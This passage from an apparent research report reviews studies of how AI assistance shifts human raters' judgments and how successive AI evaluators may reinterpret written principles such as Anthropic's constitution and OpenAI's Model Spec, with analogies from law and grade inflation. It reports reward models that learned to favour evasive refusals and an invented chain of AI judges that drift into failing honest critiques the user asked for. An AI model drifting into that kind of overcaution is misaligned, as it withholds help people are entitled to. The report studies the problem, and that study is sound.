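The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. However, Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who labelled from scratch made mostly random errors, while those who corrected a machine's labels made more systematic ones. Several raters may then agree on a label because they all failed to correct the same mistake.

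### When the AI gives reasons

Reasons can sway people even on subjects they know well. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against the right answer, and did the same for a wrong answer. After reading one or both arguments about an answer, people rated how plausible it was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Ratings from an earlier study, in which people saw no arguments, served as the comparison.

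| Argument shown | Social questions: right answer | Social questions: wrong answer | General questions: right answer | General questions: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its rating, most of all when the answer was right. Arguments for an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered those of right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers start to doubt that it is more than plausible.

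Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers. On social questions, the gap shrank from 1.77 points to 0.97 when people read both arguments, so showing both sides did not restore their original judgment. Using an assistant that only looks for flaws resembles the "against" condition, in which the average right answer to a social question would have failed with a pass mark of 3.

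The team also gave the arguments to 17 language models, with similar results. The main exception was that arguments for a right answer raised the models' ratings of it. Arguments against an answer lowered both human and AI ratings, so a person and an AI judge may agree only because they have read the same critique.

People in this study gave their ratings with the arguments on the screen, and nobody retested them without the arguments. The results show that people accept an AI's reasoning while they can see it, but not that their standards change. The same limit applies to OpenAI's 2024 work on code critics, which found that evaluators preferred the model's critiques but doesn't show how they would judge code afterwards.

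### What remains when the AI is gone

A rater may do worse after losing her AI assistant simply because she no longer has a useful tool. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) argues that to find out whether the assistant changed her, researchers should compare her with people who have a different history, such as those who never had the assistant.

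Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran three experiments on a simulated medical task. People who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it. Their follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), tested whether warnings would prevent this.

In this task, participants decide whether tissue samples made up of dark and light cells show signs of an invented disease. In one version, a sample is positive if most of its cells are dark, and in the other the colours are reversed. The AI gave advice on 60 samples. It was right about all of them except the ten with 40% dark cells, which it always called positive. In effect, it put the threshold between 30% and 40% instead of at 50%. Participants then judged 25 samples alone.

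The first experiment in the follow-up had 175 students in three groups. The table describes the version in which dark cells indicate disease, but the figures combine both versions.

| What students heard about the AI's accuracy | Errors at 40% dark cells, with the AI | Errors at 40%, alone | Errors at 60%, alone | Samples at 50% called positive, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% | 19% | 3% | 54% |
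| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 3% | 46% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 5% | 45% |

Samples with 60% dark cells are as close to the true threshold as samples with 40%, but the AI had been right about the 60% samples. On their own, students who had heard nothing about the AI's accuracy got 3% of the 60% samples wrong, compared with 19% of the samples on which the AI had misled them.

Hearing that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made students less likely to follow its bad advice, although the difference was clear only in the second half of the samples they assessed with its help. Once the students worked alone, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased reduced the bias people acquired. In a third, people who received both the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who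 worked without AI.

Knowing how often the AI is wrong doesn't tell a rater where it is wrong. Students who had heard nothing about its accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true rate of 17%, yet they followed its bad advice the most.

A 2025 experiment with 86 medical students found a larger effect. According to Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, students who had trained with a biased AI later misjudged 26% of the samples it had got wrong, compared with 1% for students who had trained without it. They also gave the AI's preferred answer to 76% of evenly mixed samples, compared with 39% for the others. On the remaining samples, their error rate was about 0%, compared with 2% for the others.

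Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single shift in threshold could explain all of these results. In a rough calculation assuming a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds, students without AI switched from negative to positive at about 51% dark cells, and those with AI at about 45%. This shift would be nearly half the distance to the AI's own threshold.

Such an average can hide large differences between people. In Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiment, the average error rate was 19%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. Error rates vary this much around a low average only when many people make few or no errors and others make many. Some raters may adopt most of an AI's rule and others none of it, so a developer should look at each rater separately.

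### From people to AI and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to an AI system and then to other people. Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second per group. They judged whether the faces in each group were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers chose it 65% of the time.

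New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave an initial answer, saw the network's answer, and decided whether to change theirs. Before working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the last block of trials with it, 61.4% of their initial answers were "more sad". They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so copying it cannot explain the rise.

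The network exaggerated the human bias because the labels were noisy. Glickman and Sharot showed this by training it on other sets of labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias of the labels towards "more sad" | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
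| Random labels with a slight bias | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

When the labels are random, the faces contain no information about them. A network that outputs "more sad" every time still matches 53% of the labels, while one that outputs it at random 53% of the time matches only about 50%. Training for accuracy therefore teaches the network to always give the slightly more common label. The same effect occurs in a chain of judges who always pick the likelier standard.

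It also complicates the rule of thumb that noise in human labels averages out while bias remains. If a model has to give a yes-or-no verdict, noise can make a small bias much larger. A well-calibrated model that instead reported a probability, such as 53%, would preserve the bias without amplifying it.

The researchers then varied both who gave the second answer and who participants thought was giving it.

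| Real source of the second answer | What participants heard | "More sad" in the first block | "More sad" in the last block | Changed their answer when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| Person | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 31.8% |
| Person | Person | No clear change | No clear change | 11.3% |

These results support treating acceptance and lasting influence as separate effects. Participants who believed that the answers came from an AI yielded in about a third of disagreements, whether the answers came from a real AI or from people posing as one. But their own answers moved by 10.7 points with the real AI and only 5.6 points with the people. The AI's answers were more biased, so participants had more bias to learn.

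In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated this by an average of 25 percentage points. Participants' own bias rose from 0.6 points to 2.7 after 30 trials with it, and in a separate group that completed five blocks it reached 5.0, about a fifth of the algorithm's bias. Participants also believed that a biased algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, although both had influenced them equally. A developer therefore can't rely on raters to report how much an assistant has affected them.

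Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but their experiment contains only one step from people to AI and one step back. People may also correct themselves. Without an AI, the first group's share of "more sad" answers fell from 57% in the first block to 52% in later ones. None of the studies described here retrained an AI system on the judgments of people it had influenced and then followed raters through several model generations, so it remains unknown from these studies whether self-correction or the AI's influence would have the stronger effect in the long run.

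### How long does the influence last?

Most of these experiments retested people within the same session, while professional raters work for months. The clearest long-term result comes from an experiment by Corbett and Tangen, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed. Corbett and Tangen had 375 people with strong misconceptions about psychology discuss the misconception with an AI, read a textbook correction, or discuss something neutral with an AI. Discussing the misconception with an AI weakened belief in it most at first. Two months later, both corrections still left people believing the misconception less than the neutral conversation did. An AI can therefore change a belief for at least two months, although correcting a factual mistake may be different from changing what someone counts as good work.

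An AI's confidence can also carry over to the people who work with it. In an experiment described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people who had worked with a very confident AI remained more confident in their own judgments after they stopped working with it. Feedback during the task reduced this effect but did not remove it. When developers ask raters for probabilities or give more weight to confident raters, some of that confidence may therefore come from the AI.

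More exposure to AI output does not always increase its influence. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) tested whether AI-generated faces influenced later ratings of hireability, trustworthiness and suitability for advancement more with each additional exposure, and found no sign that they did. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people saw a verdict or estimate from the AI on every trial, which may be easier to learn from than faces alone.

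Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors who had begun to use AI routinely found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before. Because the study had no random assignment, other changes over the same period might explain the drop. The lower detection rate could also mean that the doctors had lost some skill or had become more reluctant to call something a growth.

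### When help improves judgment

People can learn good judgment from an AI as well as bad. When an algorithm always gave the correct percentage of moving dots, the average error in participants' own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. They gave these estimates before seeing the algorithm's answer, as in the experiment with the biased algorithm.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AI* that users became more sceptical when a language model helped them judge the credibility of social media posts. They stayed cautious after the help ended, and their reasoning remained better than before. The better reasoning is more encouraging than the added caution, which would not be an improvement on its own because a person who doubts everything also rejects true posts.

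A study of AI help with judging news, reported by MIT News in June 2026, concluded that the way an AI interacts with users determines whether they learn from it or come to depend on it.

Feedback on an AI's mistakes may help people learn from its advice. Cabitza and Vicente gave medical students AI advice alone, advice with a confidence level, or advice followed by feedback on whether they and the AI had been right. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the results for these 221 students. The students later worked alone on 30 cases that depended on a diagnostic sign nobody had told them about. Those who had received feedback got 55.8% right, compared with 48.0% after advice alone and 46.2% after advice with a confidence level.

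The correct answer to all 30 cases was "positive", so a student who had merely become more willing to say "positive" would also have scored higher. The experiment therefore can't show whether students learned to discriminate better or only lowered their threshold. Developers who test raters after a period of AI assistance can avoid this problem by including both flawed and sound outputs and calculating the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately.

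### Do raters come to value different qualities?

A rater's values are harder to measure than a threshold because there is often no correct answer to compare them with. The largest field experiment took place at ICLR, the machine learning conference whose reviews developers use to train AI reviewers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for the 2025 conference to receive AI feedback. The system commented on vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. It had no access to the reviewers' scores, and reviewers could ignore its feedback.

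Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised version in 89% of 100 examples. These examples came from reviewers who had followed more than 60% of the feedback, so they represent the system's more successful cases.

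The feedback had no significant effect on average scores. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers explained their criticism in more detail without any clear change in the standard they held papers to. The researchers had chosen specificity as a goal partly based on existing reviewer guidelines, so the system promoted a quality that people had already asked for. The trial covered a single conference, so it cannot show whether reviewers kept writing more specific reviews without the system.

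The assistant's preferences could still reach later evaluators through the text of the reviews. An AI reviewer trained on the revised reviews would learn to write longer, more detailed criticism. It might also learn a narrower range of criticism, because the assistant asked reviewers to clarify concerns about methods in nearly half of its comments.

Some reviewers also use AI on their own initiative. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers at the 2024 conference used language models to help with writing. The official reviews in Ho and colleagues' second training round came from that conference.

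Seeing AI outputs can change people's criteria even without an AI judge. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, had experts, ordinary users and five language models write criteria for answers about nutrition and mathematics teaching. Each group wrote criteria first from the prompt alone and again after seeing an answer. Experts focused on facts and long-term learning, users on how easy the answer was to use, and models on whether it followed the immediate instructions.

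After the experts, users and models saw the answers, their criteria became more alike because they all wrote about features of the text in front of them. Experts still responded to errors and users to gaps, while the models did neither. The study did not test whether people adopt criteria written by a model. But it suggests that developers should collect people's criteria before showing them any outputs, and keep that first version to compare with later ones.

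People may also change their own judgments while trying to get an AI judge to agree with them. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) watched 15 practitioners use a tool for writing and testing an AI judge's criteria. The practitioners sometimes made the criteria more specific or switched to another AI judge, and sometimes changed their own judgments. Grading can lead people to revise their criteria even when no AI judge is involved, so some of these changes may have been improvements. But if a developer records only the final agreement between person and judge, nobody can tell whether the person's judgments or the AI's changed.

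There is less evidence that people come to prefer the style of AI writing. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that chatbot phrases such as "sounds good" increasingly appear in everyday conversation. But people can pick up a phrase without thinking it improves a text, and some phrases that AI systems overuse annoy readers.

Readers may also judge a text by who they think wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people gave online commenters an average rating of 3.91 when the comment was labelled as human-written, 3.15 when it was labelled as AI-written, and 3.11 when it had no label. Compared with no label, the human label raised ratings and the AI label did not lower them. If developers show raters where each answer comes from, ratings could shift when the labels or people's attitudes to AI change, even if the answers stay the same.

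## Do written principles keep successive AI evaluators to one standard?

A human rater's threshold can shift, and an AI assistant can change what the rater values, but written guidelines stay the same until somebody edits them. Developers now give AI evaluators written principles too, but each evaluator still has to decide what a phrase such as "avoid harm" means for a particular answer. The next evaluator can learn that interpretation from the earlier one's verdicts. Interpretive drift occurs when these interpretations change gradually without anyone deciding to change them.

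### Constitutional AI

The practice of grading by written principles grew out of work at Anthropic. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmful answers with labels from a model. Human guidance about harm came only from 16 short principles and a few worked examples. In the first stage of training, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to these principles. In the second stage, a model produced the labels.

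1. The model writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A feedback model sees the prompt, both answers and one principle drawn at random. One principle asks which answer is less harmful and tells the model to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.
3. The feedback model gives each answer a probability of being the better one, for example 70% and 30%. These probabilities become the label.
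4. A reward model learns from 182,831 such labels, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

The principle doesn't define "wise" or "polite", so the feedback model has to interpret them when it assigns the probabilities. Bai and colleagues describe this step as distilling a language model's interpretations of the principles into the reward model. The reward model then scores answers without the principles in its input.

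The wording of the principles still matters. When training went on too long, the model became too harsh or filled its answers with stock reassurances. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

But labels can preserve an old interpretation after the instructions change. In earlier work, the team had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless answer, and they rewarded refusals such as "I can't answer that". For the 2022 tests, the team told workers to prefer an explained objection to an evasive answer if both were equally harmless. The reward models that learned from human labels were still trained on the older data, which probably taught them to favour evasion. A developer who revises a principle may therefore have to replace the old labels too.

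### How developers use and revise published principles

Anthropic began training its Claude models on a list of separate principles in 2023. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a longer constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Anthropic reports that Claude uses this constitution to produce data, including rankings of possible responses, that can train future versions of Claude. One version's interpretation of the constitution can therefore influence the next version through the rankings. It can also influence the constitution's text, since *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors.

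OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's constitution is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec guides training and evaluation and is meant mainly for people. Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude.

OpenAI revises the Spec often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, all after a major revision in early 2025. Some of these openly widened a category, as in October 2025, when OpenAI added signs of delusions and mania to the section on self-harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced another revision in October 2026, which reorganised the guidance around five values. One is harm minimisation, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as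 keeping within strict safety limits and weighing the "foreseeable consequences" of what a model does. The same revision removed most of the detailed rules on style, so graders who judge style from the Spec have to decide more for themselves.

OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because anyone who wants a change has to make it explicit. This is true of changes to the wording, and these are not drift when they are announced. But graders can gradually count more consequences as "foreseeable" without anyone announcing it, and the developer may not know. Frequent revisions make such a shift harder to detect, because different verdicts could come from the new wording or from a new interpretation. The clearest test would use only clauses whose wording has stayed the same.

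### Three interpretations of "avoid needless harm"

In an invented example, a student asks for an honest critique of a short story she plans to enter in a competition. The plot stops making sense halfway through. Three successive AI judges grade possible answers by the principle "avoid needless harm".

The first judge takes "needless" to mean "serving no purpose for the student". It therefore passes a blunt critique, which may hurt the student but helps her, and fails mockery.

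The second judge learns from the first one's verdicts. Most of those verdicts concern clear cases, such as mockery and tactful criticism, and would have been the same if "needless" meant "avoidable with gentler wording". The second judge adopts that meaning and fails the blunt critique because a kinder one could have made the same points.

By the time the third judge is in training, the answering model has learned to avoid bluntness, and most passing answers are encouraging. The third judge learns to treat discouragement itself as a harm. It fails even a gentle critique that advises the student not to enter the story yet.

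| Answer | First judge | Second judge | Third judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks the student's talent | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Lists the faults bluntly and advises her to wait | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Lists the faults gently and advises her to wait | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Praises the story and suggests small changes | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Each judge could defend its verdicts by quoting the principle, and someone who checked only the principle's wording would find no change. Each successive judge disagrees with the one before it about only one kind of answer, but the third judge rejects both answers that would have told the student about the plot, which is what she asked for.

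### How far do AI evaluators agree about the same text?

This kind of drift can happen only if the text supports more than one interpretation. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how much room for interpretation the Model Spec leaves. They generated requests in which two legitimate values conflict and collected answers from OpenAI models. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each read the complete Spec and judged 5,000 of the answers for compliance.

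Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Pairs of evaluators agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of answers, with an average of 72.3%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If the evaluators had flagged answers at random at their average rate of 40%, two of them would have agreed 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.723 − 0.520) / (1 − 0.520) = 0.42.

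A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

A difference in strictness explains only part of the disagreement. The published rates imply that Claude 4 Sonnet alone flagged about 22.5% of the 5,000 answers, and o3 alone flagged about 9.9%. If Claude 4 Sonnet had just applied a stricter threshold to the same ranking, o3 would not have flagged any answer that Claude 4 Sonnet passed. Changing the pass mark would therefore not make the two evaluators agree.

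In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The Spec calls for factual accuracy. o3 passed the resulting curriculum because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out well-established theories. In another case, about how banks assess loans, o3 was stricter. It judged that the answer needed a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the answer as educational. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the Spec, not from oversights. This report defines these as differences in standards, not evaluator errors.

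In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) found frequent disagreement on real conversations too, although evaluators would probably agree more often on these than on requests designed to create conflicts. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's earlier constitution and had five open models apply each rule to 1,000 conversations. For 20 of the rules, the models split on more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they split on over 85%.

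These shares look high partly because a conversation counts if even one of the five models dissents. If each model independently disagreed with the common view in just 13% of conversations, at least one would disagree in about half of them.

He and colleagues also tested whether the models tended to interpret rules broadly, by their purpose, or narrowly, by their wording. They told each model to apply a rule each way and, where the two verdicts were opposite, checked which one matched the model's verdict without either instruction. On average, all five models leaned towards the broad interpretation, although most leaned narrow on some rules. In iterated learning, a shared leaning acts as a shared prior, so a chain of such judges might widen many principles over time. This is only a prediction, because He and colleagues didn't train any judge on another's verdicts.

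### From disagreement to change over time

Both studies compare different models at one point in time, so they don't show that any evaluator's interpretation changed. But they suggest how results could shift when a developer changes models. In Zhang and colleagues' test, replacing o3 with Claude 4 Sonnet as the grader would have raised the share of flagged answers from 35.5% to 48.1%, with the same answers and the same Spec.

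Comparisons of successive models need to distinguish between models that answer and models that grade. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six OpenAI models as answerers on 596 prompts. A single grader, GPT-5 Thinking, used the Spec and a short rubric for each prompt to score every answer five times from 1 to 7. An answer counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 84% and 87% for two later models.

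Using one grader keeps the interpretation of the Spec consistent, so the scores are comparable. But they can't show whether a newer grader would interpret the Spec the same way. The grader also gave its highest compliance rate to answers from its own model. Those answers may have been better, but AI judges often favour answers from related models.

A test of interpretive drift would reverse the design by keeping the answers and the text fixed and changing the grader. Much of the material for such a test already exists. To check their rubrics, Guo and Wolfe wrote hypothetical answers and had people label them as compliant or not. When a grader's verdict differed from the human label, someone examined whether the fault lay in the rubric, the grader's interpretation or the label. A developer could repeat this check with every new grader. The panel used by He and colleagues would also allow a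 small version of the test, because it includes two successive models from each of two families, Qwen and Gemma. However, if the older and newer models differed on the same rule and conversation, the cause could be a change in either ability or interpretation.

### What law adds

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have clear cases and unclear ones, a feature he called open texture. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly applies to a car, but its application to a toy car is debatable. The people who write a rule cannot foresee every case, so whoever applies it to an unclear one has to make a choice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) similarly argues that vague or conflicting principles in AI training leave annotators and training algorithms substantial discretion over how to rank outputs.

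Courts limit this discretion through precedent, the practice of following earlier rulings. He and colleagues note that precedent makes rulings more predictable and narrows the range of acceptable interpretations. Courts also hear appeals, and legislatures leave records of what they intended. Constitutional AI as Bai and colleagues designed it has no comparable safeguards.

Following precedent can also extend a change from case to case. In the 19th century, American courts generally held a manufacturer liable for a careless mistake only to the person who had bought the product directly from it. New York's highest court made an exception in 1852 for mislabelled poison, because poison threatens human life. Later cases applied the exception to a scaffold and a coffee urn, and in 1916 the court applied it to a car with a defective wheel in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* Judges could cite earlier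 rulings at each step, but an exception for unusually dangerous goods had grown to include an ordinary product.

The critiques of the student's story can show how this happens. Suppose bluntness is scored from 0 to 10, and the record starts with two rulings, a pass for a critique at 3 and a fail for one at 7. Each new judge follows the nearest recorded ruling and adds its own verdict to the record. The boundary between passing and failing starts at 5, halfway between the two rulings.

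| New critique | Nearest ruling | Verdict | Boundary afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 7, fail | Fail | 4.25 |
| 4.4 | 5.5, fail | Fail | 3.7 |
| 3.8 | 4.4, fail | Fail | 3.4 |

The critiques at 4.4 and 3.8 would have passed under the original two rulings. Every judge followed precedent, and the order of the cases determined which way the boundary moved. If the first new critique had been at 4.5, it would have passed, and the boundary would have moved up to 5.75.

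The original rulings still limit how far the boundary can move. As long as the pass at 3 stands, the boundary cannot fall below 3. If the two original rulings had been at 4.5 and 5.5, the boundary could not have left that range. Precedent therefore limits drift most when the record has rulings close to the boundary on both sides.

Ronald Dworkin's comparison of law to a chain novel, in *Law's Empire* (1986), explains why judges may want their interpretation of the law to change. Several authors write a novel in turn, and each must continue the story so that it fits the earlier chapters and becomes the best novel it can be. The need to fit slows change, while the aim of improving the story encourages it, though a changed interpretation isn't necessarily a better one.

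Each author in Dworkin's chain novel reads all the earlier chapters. An AI judge trained only on its predecessor's latest verdicts has no access to the first rulings, much like a player in a game of telephone who never hears the original message. A developer can include the original rulings in every training set, but they will have little effect if newer verdicts vastly outnumber them.

### More detailed rules

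Rewording a rule can remove much of the disagreement about it. To test this, He et al. had one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, apply each of five rules under 12 instructions for interpreting it, most adapted from legal practice. They measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when all 12 verdicts were the same, to 1, when they split evenly. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers favoured those that reduced disagreement. The table shows shortened versions of three of the rules, with results for 5,000 other conversations.

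| Original rule | Revised rule | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and independence | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

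Most of the seven people who reviewed these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet the first two revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. A neutral account of the history of slavery neither opposes slavery nor promotes it, so it arguably fails the original rule and passes the revised one. Evaluators may have agreed more partly because the revised rule requires less. He et al. acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its authors intended. One of their methods penalised large edits to the text, but a small edit, such as adding "not", can reverse a rule's meaning.

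Detail can cause other problems. The Model Spec is long and specific, but Zhang and colleagues found places where its rules conflict. For example, its instruction to assume that users have good intentions can be a reason to answer a request, while its safety rules weigh against answering. Anthropic warns that specific rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, and keeps them mainly for a few high-stakes prohibitions. For everything else, it relies on explaining its reasons. A reason can rule out some interpretations. If the principle in the story example had included the explanation that honest criticism helps writers improve, the third judge's interpretation would have been hard to defend. But later judges will have to interpret the explanation too, because it is also written in general words.

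An easier option is to keep the rule and tell evaluators how to interpret it. When He and colleagues gave all five models on their panel the same instruction, such as "interpret the rule narrowly", disagreement usually fell. Many kinds of instruction reduced disagreement for some rules, but only a few did for others. The choice of instruction also partly sets the standard. A narrow interpretation of factual accuracy favours o3's verdict on the homeschool curriculum, while a broad one favours Claude 4 Sonnet's.

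### Worked examples and recorded rulings

Worked examples show what a principle means in a particular case. The Model Spec uses short ones that usually pair a compliant answer with a non-compliant one, often on a hard prompt near the boundary. In the bluntness example, such pairs are the rulings that most limit how far the boundary can move. Easy examples limit it much less, because judges with quite different standards would all accept them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the examples added in October 2026 have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If so, those examples will do little to stop drift.

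OpenAI keeps the number of examples small, so most borderline cases have no close match among them. The examples also demonstrate a preferred writing style, which an evaluator that learns from them may treat as part of the principle.

Guo and Wolfe gave the grader a rubric for every prompt in their test. They found that the rubrics made the grading more accurate, although in theory the Spec should have been enough. Models helped write the rubrics, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt and rubric. Such review is practical for 596 prompts, but people can't review a rubric for every answer that an evaluator grades during training.

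Recorded rulings are easier to collect in large numbers, since evaluators produce them anyway. But later evaluators may copy old mistakes or follow a gradual shift in the rulings. Recording who made each ruling, when, and under which version of the text would let a developer trace such a shift. Before a new ruling becomes a precedent, the developer could compare it with the earliest rulings as well as the most recent. Both precautions take human time, and the comparison needs early rulings that people still consider correct.

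An outside check can show where a model's interpretation differs from the public's. OpenAI compared people's views of model answers with the rankings of a GPT-5 Thinking ranker that applied the Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A developer with limited time for human review could start with rulings on those topics. But a disagreement doesn't show whether the model has misread the written principles or the public would prefer a different rule.

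## What does grade inflation show about drifting standards?

Universities also grade by written principles, and each new generation of teachers has to interpret them. Wellesley College reserves an A for students who satisfy all the reasonable demands of a course "with conspicuous excellence". In 2003 its faculty acknowledged that their grading did not match the college's written standards, according to Wellesley College's *About the Grading Policy*.

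Grade inflation is a rise in grades that better work does not explain. It has gone on for decades among graders who mostly acted in good faith, and several universities have tried to stop it. No series of AI evaluators has a record nearly as long.

### Decades of rising grades

American colleges convert letter grades to points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and average them into a grade point average (GPA). Rojstaczer and Healy (2010), in *Grading in American Colleges and Universities*, found that GPAs had risen nationwide by roughly 0.1 points per decade since the 1960s, or about 0.01 points a year, which is too little for any one teacher to notice. KUNC's *Study: The Most Common Grade Given By Colleges Is An 'A'* (2011) reported their later finding that A's made up 43% of all grades, up from 15% in 1960 and 31% in 1988.

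Grades at Harvard and Princeton have risen further. The Harvard figures in the table come from *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025), a report by the college's dean of undergraduate education. The Princeton figures come from the Office of the Dean of the College's *Undergraduate Grading Report for AY 2024-2025* and The Daily Princetonian (2026). The last row shows first-class degrees, the highest class in England. Its figures come from the Office for Students' *Sector-level analysis of degree classifications over time* (2025) and The Independent's *Grade inflation at English universities falls for first time in a decade*, which cover slightly different sets of universities.

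| Grade | Early figure | Middle figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, A | 24% (2005) | 40.3% (2015) | 60.2% (2025) |
| Princeton, A− to A+ | 39.3% (2005) | 41.8% (2010–13) | 66.7% (2024–25) |
| England, first-class degree | 15.8% (2010–11) | 37.4% (2020–21) | 28.8% (2023–24) |

Some of the rise was sudden. *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026) lists the yearly share of A's in Harvard's philosophy courses from 2015–16 on: 30%, 32%, 33%, 44%, 41%, 54%, 58%, 55%, 59%, 62% and 66%. Two jumps, of 11 and 13 points, together equaled two-thirds of the total increase. The second came in 2020–21, when Harvard taught remotely, and the share never returned to its earlier level.

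### How good-faith graders become lenient

Teachers learn what an A means partly from the grades their colleagues give. When Claybaugh's office surveyed Harvard faculty in 2025, newcomers were surprised at how lenient the grading was. Teachers also knew that students would compare their courses with others, and didn't want to be outliers. Newcomers who adopt the local norm help set it for the next ones. Of all the causes of grade inflation, this one has the closest counterpart in AI evaluation, where a new judge learns the norm from earlier verdicts.

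However, many teachers' grades had drifted further than their own idea of good work. About half of those surveyed said they could not award the grades students had earned. An AI judge trained on those grades would learn only the lenient standard, because the labels contain no information about the stricter one the teachers still had in mind.

Students' evaluations of their teachers add to the pressure to grade generously. Harvard made these evaluations compulsory in 2008, and teachers without tenure fear that low scores will harm their careers. Harvard's analysis found that grades only weakly predict the scores, but teachers who believe otherwise may still grade generously. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014), however, found that evaluations fell by 0.11 points on a four-point scale in departments that had to lower their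 grades.

Students' course choices can raise average grades even if no teacher grades differently. Suppose one course gives A's to 30% of its students and another to 60%. If students split evenly between them, 45% of all grades are A's. If 70% of students take the lenient course, the share rises to 51%. In 1996 Cornell University began publishing median course grades, hoping that students would take more demanding courses. According to Butcher and colleagues, more students chose lenient ones instead, and grade inflation accelerated.

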